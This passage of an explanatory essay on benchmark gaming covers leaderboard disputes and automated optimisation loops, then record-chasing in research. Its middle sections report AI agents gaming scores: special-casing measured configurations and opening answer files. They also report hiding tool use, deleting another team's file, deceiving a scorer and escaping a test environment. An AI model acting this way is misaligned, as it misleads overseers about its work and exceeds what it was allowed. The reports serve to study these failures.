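The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. But the experiment shows only that the gains didn't carry over to MMLU, which doesn't measure how well a model answers open-ended questions from other people. A test with users who had never visited the Arena would have been more informative.

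The effect of this gain on real votes is also uncertain. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that figure was measured on existing models. A model trained heavily on Arena questions might do better with GPT-4o than with human voters, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart.

### What did the organisers dispute?

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which builds language models and competes on the Arena. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals' models. The Arena also has a financial interest, since it sells evaluations to model developers.

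LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the recommendations but disputes most of the main findings.

| Subject | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | LMArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models' share | 8.9% of the data for fully open-source models | 40.9% if models with downloadable weights count as open |
| Gain from private testing | About 50 or 100 points | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive |
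| Identical copies | 17 points apart | Within the margin of error |
| Training on Arena data | Win rate up by 112% | ArenaHard has no human votes and does not represent the Arena |
| Access to private tests | Mainly a few preferred companies | Any company, as capacity allows |
| Policy on private tests | Unstated | Public since 1 March 2024 |
| Choice of models for contests | Favours large companies | Favours the best models, for the visitors' benefit |

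The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. The paper counts models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones, whose developers also share more of how they made them. Its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. Both sides are right about the identical copies. The difference between the copies' scores was within the margin of error, and the experiment was meant to show that a company can benefit from such errors.

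The dispute over how much a company gains from private testing is more substantial. LMArena fairly objects that the researchers chose the spread of ratings in the original simulation arbitrarily, but its own estimate of 11 points seems to include only luck. By the same calculation as before, the best of 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each would be rated about 14 points too high. New votes remove that error, but the company keeps the advantage of having found, among dozens of variants, the one that voters like best. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate and argues that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." People who want to know which chatbot users enjoy can agree, but those who use the ranking to judge whose research is better have reason to object, because a company that tested only one variant might have done just as well if it had tested 27.

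LMArena reports that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models from January 2025 onwards, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The paper counts only four, over a shorter period, and explains that Cohere submitted them for this study and had never tested privately before. The policy on unreleased models was public, but LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that every company may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. Even if every company knew the rule, those that can build dozens of variants would benefit most. Whether that is fair depends on what people want the leaderboard to reward, which more data wouldn't settle.

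### The rules in 2026

The paper's most urgent demand was that Arena publish every score permanently, including those from private tests. It also proposed limiting each company's private variants, for example to three at a time. The organisers have adopted neither proposal. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets companies test multiple variants as capacity allows. Arena shares the results with them privately and then removes the anonymous models from the site.

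The Arena has changed how it treats the winner of such a test. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), the site labeled a score "provisional" only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and it removed the label after 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This covers more cases, although the current policy doesn't say how many votes are enough. Basing the final rating on the new votes alone would remove the luck from private testing, while adding them to the old votes would only dilute it.

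Another rule addresses the Llama 4 case. A company can now have its model ranked shortly before the public release, but it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

The site also keeps a public list of retired models, as the paper recommended. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current version describes models' chances of appearing as typically uniform, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. Arena says its calculation corrects for unequal chances. That can remove bias from the ratings,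 but a company whose models appear more often still collects more questions.

Companies can also gain an advantage without doing anything. In March 2026 the Arena began turning some ordinary conversations into contests partway through. It found that models did better when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company, and in May it added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation to remove this effect.

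### How many tasks does a developer have to train for?

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tasks into one ranking, and the method of combining them affects how easily a developer can win by training for a few. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats such a leaderboard as an election in which each task is a voter who ranks the models. Training on a task's test data is like bribing that voter to move one candidate up. For each model, the researchers calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it in first place.

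The simplest rule is to average the scores. If Gᵢ is the most that training could add to a model's score on task i, with the gains sorted from largest to smallest, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × (leader's average − model's average)

where m is the number of tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on each of ten tasks and the leader averages 70%. The model needs 100 extra points in total. Training on a task's test data can add up to 40, so three tasks are enough.

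An alternative is the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Suppose the same model beats half its rivals on every task, while the leader beats 90%. Over ten tasks, the total gap is 10 × 0.4, or 4. Training on a task can add only about 0.5, so the developer needs to train on about eight tasks to close the gap. The win rate is harder to manipulate in this example because rivals' win rates already cover most of the possible range, whereas their accuracies are close together compared with the jump to 100% from training on a task.

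The researchers applied four rules to two real leaderboards, one for MMLU and one for BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks). One of them, the pairwise majority rule, ranks a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
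| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is clearly the most resistant to manipulation for a typical model, but a company is more likely to aim for first place if its model is already close. Among the strongest contenders, mean win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise majority. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would be enough for about 1% of models to reach first place under the average, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. On MMLU, only three of the 22 models could win with five tasks or fewer under the average, and one of those must be the leader, which needs none.

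The calculation assumes that training on a task raises its score to 100% without lowering scores on other tasks, so real developers would probably need to train on more tasks. The researchers also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

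Mean win rate also has a weakness, because adding other models can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. B's developer then enters two more models, which lose to both A and B on those two tasks but finish behind B and ahead of A on the third. A now has six wins and B has seven, although neither model has changed. The evaluation suite HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate but used the average score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are included. Pairwise majority avoids this problem for any two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neither of the two leaderboards had such a cycle at the top.

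### Which of these methods break the rules?

A company can enter a customised version of its model on a leaderboard and use that version's rating to promote the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. The organisers said only that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They later replied that the Arena had always published results only for publicly available models, and by that standard the experimental Maverick did not belong on the leaderboard. Meta at worst broke an unclear rule, but its advertisement was still misleading because the rating belonged to a different model.

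A company could also rig the vote, which would be a clearer violation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites studies showing that people can cheaply identify which model wrote an anonymous answer and then vote for it, but it did not look for such votes itself. The Arena limits votes per internet address, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

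In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, most of these are cases of adversarial Goodhart, but they work in different ways.

| Action | How it affects the score | Arena's rules in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the best of many private variants | Adds luck by selection (a non-causal cobra effect) | Allowed, with a preliminary score at first |
| Tuning a model to voters' tastes | Changes a cause of votes other than quality (a normal cobra effect) | Allowed |
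| Organising votes for one's own model | Sets the proxy directly (metric manipulation) | The site removes suspicious votes |
| Ranking one model before release and releasing another | Attaches a score to the wrong model | The site removes the model |

The last case can be explained without Goodhart's law. Even if votes had perfectly measured the quality of the experimental Maverick, its rating would not have measured that of the version people downloaded.

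## What happens when AI systems optimise the score themselves?

In the cases so far, people decided what to try next, but AI models can now do this too. A model writes a program, software scores it, and the model uses the score to write a better one. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, lists FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Autoresearch as examples. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, note that AI agents increasingly carry out whole machine learning projects in which a single test score decides success.

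The company with the complaint letters could set up such a loop in four steps.

1. Score the current program on the 100 test letters.
2. Have a model write a revised version, based on the current program and its results.
3. Score the revised version, and keep it only if it scores higher.
4. Go back to step 2.

Once a person has chosen the score and started the loop, it can run without anyone approving the individual changes. If scoring takes a minute, the loop could make as many submissions in a month as the Netflix Prize received in almost three years.

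### Searching for faster programs

Gallego ran loops of this kind on 22 tasks in programming graphics chips (GPUs), 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. The aim of each task was to make a working program faster. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on the tasks separately, for 10 to 15 rounds each.

The programs had to work for many configurations, such as different input sizes. The loop measured them on three. If f is a program's speed on one configuration, as a share of the highest speed the chip could sustain, the score was

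S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3) if all the results were correct, and 0 otherwise

After the last round, Gallego ran the final program on a hidden configuration and compared its speed with the starting program's on the same configuration. A demanding configuration slows down both programs, so this comparison avoids a problem with the rebuilt ImageNet test, where programs scored lower mostly because the new images were harder.

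In 53 searches, the final program was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the program gave wrong results or missed the same 1.05 threshold on the hidden configuration. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 18% to 43%, and even that range treats the 53 searches as independent, although many used the same tasks. Gallego used a single type of chip and presents the study as evidence that the problem exists, not as a precise estimate of its frequency.

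### Eight times faster, or 10% slower

In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to speed up a step used in cryptographic proofs. The calculation depends on a number called the degree, which was 2 in every measured configuration and 3 in the hidden one. In the fourth round, the model added a fast route for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". The score rose, so the loop kept the change. The final program was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the hidden one. Its results on the hidden configuration were still correct, so a check for correctness alone would have missed the slowdown.

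Engineers often have good reason to write a fast route for the case their users need most, but the instructions for this task required a program that handled configurations in general and forbade fixing configuration values in advance. The winning program complied with the wording by reading the degree while running, and then took a fast route if the degree was 2.

When Gallego repeated the search, the new winner had no special route for degree 2. It was still 5.3 times as fast on the measured configurations but only 0.89 times as fast on the hidden one, so the failure did not depend on one particular idea. But in a repeat of another search, the original win never recurred.

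### How the wins failed

Gallego identifies four ways in which a win can be misleading. In the table, a speed of 1 is that of the starting program.

| What happened | Wins | Example: measured speed | Example: hidden speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast on the measured configurations, neglected elsewhere | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong results outside the measured configurations | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong results |
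| A method that suited only the measured data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| A route written for the hidden configuration | 4, counted as carrying over | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Benign: no room to improve on the hidden configuration | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

A model can neglect a hidden configuration without writing an explicit fast route. In a multiplication task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a routine that each measured calculation used three times. The hidden configuration used it 15 times, which overloaded the chip's fastest storage. The program's speed fell from 2.10 times the starting speed to 0.34 times, and the model never mentioned the hidden configuration in its written reasoning over ten rounds.

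Wrong results can go undetected because the loop never runs the faulty code. The program that was 36.5 times as fast had an incorrect constant that only the hidden configuration used.

A method can also suit the measured data too closely. One program was measured on numbers spread evenly over many groups, and it lost nearly all its advantage when most of the numbers fell into a few groups. Another, a physics simulation, ran at 0.96 times its starting speed on the two larger measured grids. Its overall score still rose by 13% because the scoring rule let a large gain on the smallest grid outweigh those two losses. To produce that score, it must have run about 1.6 times as fast on the smallest grid.

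The four wins with a route for the hidden configuration came from a mistake in the study, which had revealed that configuration in three task descriptions. Gallego then repeated those tasks with and without the disclosure. Seven of nine programs passed the hidden test with it and eight of nine without it, so the leak had little effect on the overall pass rate. But removing the disclosure slowed one program from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times.

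In the two benign cases, the hidden configuration was already running at the limit of the chip's memory, so no program could have run much faster. Excluding these two gives 14 misleading wins out of 53, or 26%. Adding the four that benefited from the disclosure gives 18, or 34%. The sorting involves some judgment. An AI model assigned the causes under Gallego's review, and a second AI grader agreed on the exact category in 15 of 21 cases.

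The other 37 wins carried over, and all but those four appear to be real improvements. On one task, the models' programs ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the starting program even though the hidden configuration used a different kind of arithmetic.

### Why were so few rounds enough?

One Kaggle competition received 24,263 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting. By contrast, Gallego's loops ran for at most 15 rounds, but about a quarter of their wins were misleading.

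The number of test items explains part of the difference. Kaggle's public test sets usually contained thousands of items, while each loop measured three configurations. As with reused test sets, the possible inflation grows with √(k/N), but here k is the amount of feedback. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds would take about 530 configurations, even if the loop revealed only whether each new program had beaten the old one.

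A program can detect which configuration it is running and behave differently for each, so whoever writes it has more control than someone tuning an image classifier. Gallego's hidden configurations are a more demanding test than Kaggle's private items, because Gallego chose configurations that differed in kind from the measured ones, whereas Kaggle's private items usually came from the same random draw as the public ones.

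This is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Ordinary programs that are fast on one configuration are usually fast on another, but the loop can select unusual programs that aren't.

Gallego attributes the failures to selection alone, because nobody had asked the models to game the test. That seems too strong, since Opus 4.7 called degree 2 the benchmark case when it proposed the change, before the loop had selected anything. Models may have learned this behaviour in training. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that a model trained by reinforcement learning can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem called reward hacking.

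### How often do agents cheat?

Most of Gallego's programs at least followed the wording of their instructions. Other researchers have measured how often agents do things that a reasonable person would recognise as off limits.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult work in ten categories, along with an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file contains a clue to where the answer is stored. Trying to open the answer counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue doesn't. The overall rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%, averaged over the ten categories, though one category instead measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

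The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

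Three models appear in both rankings.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 had a far lower cheating rate than the other two on both tests. Which of the others cheated more depends on the test, and all three rates are higher on CheatBench. An agent's rate also depends heavily on the task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in all of CheatBench's office assignments but in only 2% of its board games. The supporting software also matters, as Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its developer's own software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. None of these figures can therefore be taken as the rate at which a model cheats in ordinary use.

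The wording of a task can change whether a model uses outside help. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model's ability meant its own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. A model built to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. However, GPT-6 Astra never disclosed in its final answers that it had used the program, which counts against this reading.

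Misunderstanding can't explain every case. In a CheatBench task on protein design, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work, but opened the file in its next step. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it.

Government testers use narrower definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases.

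### What this does to benchmark scores

A cheating rate doesn't measure how much cheating inflates benchmark scores. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this for programming. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had found tests that rejected correct solutions, and *TESTJACK* looked for tests that accepted incorrect ones. AI agents re-examined 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. An agent could overturn a pass only with a new test that the official solution passed and the submitted one failed. A second agent checked that the task required the behaviour being tested.

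They overturned 1,545 of the passes, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one run, a program had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one, and the official tests checked only the size. The agent's program cut the end off the file, which made it smaller but unreadable.

The 34.4% also includes honest oversights, such as an unusual input the agent forgot to handle, so it is not a cheating rate. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants working software, because the score was too high either way, but it matters more for predicting how better models will behave. They should overlook fewer requirements, but they may also find more ways around a test. On CheatBench, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and acted on a smaller share of those they found.

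### Is this the same as human SOTA-chasing?

Researchers who keep and publish whatever beats the record are following the same selection rule as step 3 of the loop. Both produce a mixture of real and illusory improvements, and the illusory ones can arise without anyone intending them.

But people notice things that a score leaves out. A researcher who reads a program and finds a fast route labelled "the benchmark case" can reject it, while the loop receives only a higher score. Automated searches also produce far more attempts than anyone can read. Faisal reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

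Researchers also publish under their own names and can lose their standing if they are caught cheating. An agent has no career to protect, and catching one does little to deter the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no teammates' work to see, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any earlier work.

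AI developers do have reputations to protect, and they can change a model's behaviour more directly than anyone can change a profession's. Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. But a published cheating rate is itself a benchmark, and developers have an incentive to lower it whether or not their models become more honest. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

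## Why do researchers chase records, and does it help or harm the field?

Many researchers choose to chase records because a record helps them publish, raise money and promote their work, whereas an automated loop chases a score because someone programmed it to keep whatever scores higher.

### What reviewers ask for

Most papers that propose a new neural network method follow the same plan, according to Trosten, a researcher at the Norwegian university UiT. They present the method, test it on a few well-known benchmarks and show that it beats all previously published methods, which makes it worth publishing.

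Reviewers can reject a paper solely because it doesn't set a record. The computational linguist Anna Rogers opened an essay on SOTA-chasing with a three-line review from 2019. The reviewer, for the large language-processing conference EMNLP, objected mainly that the results did not beat the state of the art. Rogers blames such reviews on hurried reviewing, the volume of new papers and the glorification of benchmarks. Beckham, in *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, accepts records as a goal for engineers, since people want the best available program driving their car, but objects when reviewers reject a paper for missing a record it never claimed.

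Reviewers have practical reasons to look for a record. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) received about 3,000 papers in November 2021, roughly ten times as many as EMNLP had in 1999. Software assigned the ACL papers to reviewers, and all authors had to review, including students and people from other areas. Only a specialist can judge whether a new idea about grammar is any good, but anyone can check whether one number in a table is higher than the rest. Authors who can't count on a specialist reviewer therefore have good reason to supply such a number.

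Poor reviewing may have made the habit worse, but it didn't start it, because the EMNLP review came before ACL adopted this system and similar complaints are much older. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) objected to a "hyper-focus" on benchmark datasets. It quoted the editor of a leading journal, who had complained in 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on a standard collection of datasets without regard to any larger task.

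Some critics instead blame a lack of leadership. In the 1980s and 1990s, programme managers such as Charles Wayne at DARPA picked benchmarks to serve long-term plans. Today, a student who needs a paper for the next conference can look up the current record on a website and try to beat it. Koch and Peterson think outsiders still steer the field, but companies have largely replaced the government. They report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Both accounts can be true if students choose freely among benchmarks that a few large organisations mostly created.

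Chasing a record is also a safe choice. Koch and Peterson argue that the easiest way to set one is to make a small change to the current record-holding model. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, even if the gains shrink over time, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

A record also makes good advertising. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search methods, requires participants to sign a form agreeing not to advertise their results. Participants approve of the rule but find it hard not to boast.

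### Eight researchers and the rankings they distrust

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they use language model leaderboards. They recruited the participants through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through acquaintances. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Three worked on language processing, two on how people use computers, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area.

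| Finding | Researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Prefer rankings by human vote to fixed benchmarks | 8 of 8 |
| Choose models mainly on other people's recommendations | 7 of 8 |
| Know that developers can tune models for fixed benchmarks | 7 of 8 |
| Want leaderboards to show what a model costs | 7 of 8 |
| Knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand | 5 of 8 |
| Feel pressure to compare their work with the state of the art | 3 of 8 |

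Only the three researchers who worked on language processing felt this pressure. One of them called the comparison "a tradition". The researchers who study how people use computers said their reviewers accept papers based on older models. Those in systems and privacy said their field judges work by its theoretical guarantees.

Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding, which they describe as a paradox, is that the interviewees distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. This seems less paradoxical than the title suggests, because a ranking too unreliable to separate first place from third can still rule out the bottom half, which is roughly how the interviewees said they used leaderboards. Five of the eight had also barely heard of leaderboards before the study, so they can't have relied on them much.

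The difference between fields is more informative because it suggests that the pressure comes from what reviewers in a field expect rather than from researchers' own faith in the numbers. But the evidence comes from one to three people per field, none of them a professor. Having to compare a method with the best existing one is also a weaker requirement than having to beat it.

### What critics say the field loses

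The most common complaint is that papers report better numbers and explain less. A 2019 question-answering contest brought together 18 datasets. Some contained questions written by paid crowd workers, some contained questions written by experts, and others used questions from real searches. The organisers used six for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Trying several ways of dividing the datasets could have shown which kinds of questions prepare a program to answer which other kinds. Instead, the contest's website led with a leaderboard and congratulations to the winners.

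Contests can show which types of method work best, as well as who won. An overview of a TREC evaluation in 2020 grouped the entries by type of method and found that language models such as BERT did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods.

Koch and Peterson describe a slower loss of the same kind. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so researchers could get credit for methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced learning curves, and researchers now have less reason to work on such methods. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, argue against tables of scores altogether, partly because they consider the tables irrelevant to knowledge. That goes too far, because DARPA's speech contests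 produced little more than a comparison of scores, and that was enough to settle a long dispute.

Critics also say that record-chasing crowds out other work. Conferences on computational linguistics used to attract more linguists, philosophers, psychologists and dictionary makers, many of whom no longer feel welcome. Some reviewers dismiss hand-built resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings, because BERT works so well without them. But a decline in older work doesn't prove harm, because a field should drop methods when it finds better ones. To show harm, critics need cases in which researchers abandoned an idea that would have succeeded. Neural networks are nearly such a case, since many researchers lost interest in them in the 1990s after a rival method matched their benchmark scores.

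A third complaint is about exaggerated claims. By 2019, some evaluations had reported that machines translated as well as people. The organisers of the main translation contest urged great caution about such results, and their own evaluation that year did not confirm the previous year's findings of parity. Some critics feared that disappointment would cause another funding collapse like the one in the 1980s. So far funding has grown instead, and the systems have become far more capable. The claims of parity may still have misled people who relied on machine translations at the time.

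Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a record on one can't establish a general ability such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Any dataset is a limited collection that particular people made for particular purposes. They compare benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a children's book, visited by a Muppet, that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for things found on a wall and another for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

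This is a problem of construct validity, and adding tasks doesn't remove it. Today's language models can do many different things, so claims about their general ability are better supported than they were in BERT's time. But a combined score still depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose to include.

### How concentrated is the research?

If everyone competes on the same few datasets, flaws in those datasets affect the whole field. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated research had become on a few datasets, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text.

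They calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset, then

G = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄) ] × n/(n − 1)

The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The double sum is 360 and 2n²x̄ is 800, so G is 360/800 × 4/3, or 0.60. The median G for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

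Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. In the example, that increase would raise the leading dataset's share from about 62% of uses to 70%. The trend was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the statistical model.

Many of the popular datasets were made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use in papers, compared with less than 27.4% in half of the language tasks. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Google and Microsoft, accounted for more than half of all dataset use.

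Some concentration is useful because researchers need a shared test to compare methods and time to find out what a benchmark measures. Large datasets are also expensive to make. The findings therefore show that research was concentrated, but not that it was too concentrated. They also end in 2021, before chatbots became widely used. Developers now report dozens of scores for each new model, so the figures may not describe current practice.

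Face recognition shows how concentrating on a few datasets can do harm. Papers in that field mostly used eight datasets, several of which represented some racial groups much better than others, and one sex much better than the other. Police were already using the technology. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight datasets, and those four accounted for about a third of uses.

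### When the score is a solved theorem

Mathematicians have recently made a similar complaint about a score that contains no error. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them posted (Tao, 2026). Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came shortly after an AI system solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

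The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises their reasoning. Solving a problem is both a means to conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually meant that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught the idea, and after some decades it might appear in a textbook. A company that wants to show what its model can do needs only the answer, and needs it quickly. The medallists warn that producing answers in bulk could destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow.

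The medallists also object that some companies announced results before anyone had time to write them up properly or credit earlier work, which led to disputes over plagiarism. Teachers set problems mainly to develop the skills that research requires, and the medallists worry that students who get the answers from a machine may not develop them.

Luck, contamination and faulty tests can all inflate a benchmark score, but a proved theorem is true. The medallists are complaining about what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Mathematicians had to understand something new to solve a hard problem, so solutions were a good sign of understanding. Companies can now produce solutions with AI instead. Nobody knows whether mathematicians will understand less as a result, because the change is only months old and there is no agreed measure of understanding. AI proofs can contain new ideas,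 and the medallists say that people will have to develop these and connect them with the rest of mathematics.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published an explanation of why he had not signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The example shows that mathematics can cope with one enormous proof, but it is weaker evidence about hundreds of proofs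 arriving at once, which is what worries the medallists.

### The mistake that made machine learning

Moritz Hardt, a prominent defender of benchmarks, begins an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems with the criticisms against them. Critics say that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming, reinforce social biases, exploit the people who label the data and favour large companies, and Hardt agrees that "all of this is true."

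Hardt's defence is that the field has made real progress, mainly by competing on leaderboards. Benchmarks must therefore have worked in some sense, even though researchers ignored the statistical advice to keep test sets locked away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". This judgement was made in hindsight, as Hardt acknowledges, and it doesn't explain how benchmarks helped.

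In most sciences, other researchers decide slowly what a result is worth, weighing its accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation, and argue that in the early decades of AI research it led mainly to feuds between rival schools. Benchmarks replaced it with a single number. Funders could see what they were getting, newcomers knew what to work on, and researchers could make progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is. They conclude that the field's most dramatic progress came largely from letting outsiders set its goals and adopting narrow tests.

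Koch and Peterson place the slump in AI research before DARPA's 1987 speech contest, while Quanta Magazine says the contest's result helped bring on the slump. Koch and Peterson's order is more convincing, because DARPA had cut its funding before anyone proposed the contest.

They also blame benchmarks for what they call a monoculture. Bigger neural networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, so researchers concentrated on making them bigger. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how this reinforced itself. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to understand that other researchers struggled to judge them by anything but their scores.

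The evidence for a monoculture is mostly the surge in papers on neural networks after AlexNet, which left rival methods with a much smaller share of researchers' attention. Publication counts can't show whether this happened because benchmarks were biased against rival methods or because neural networks were better.

### Would the progress have come anyway?

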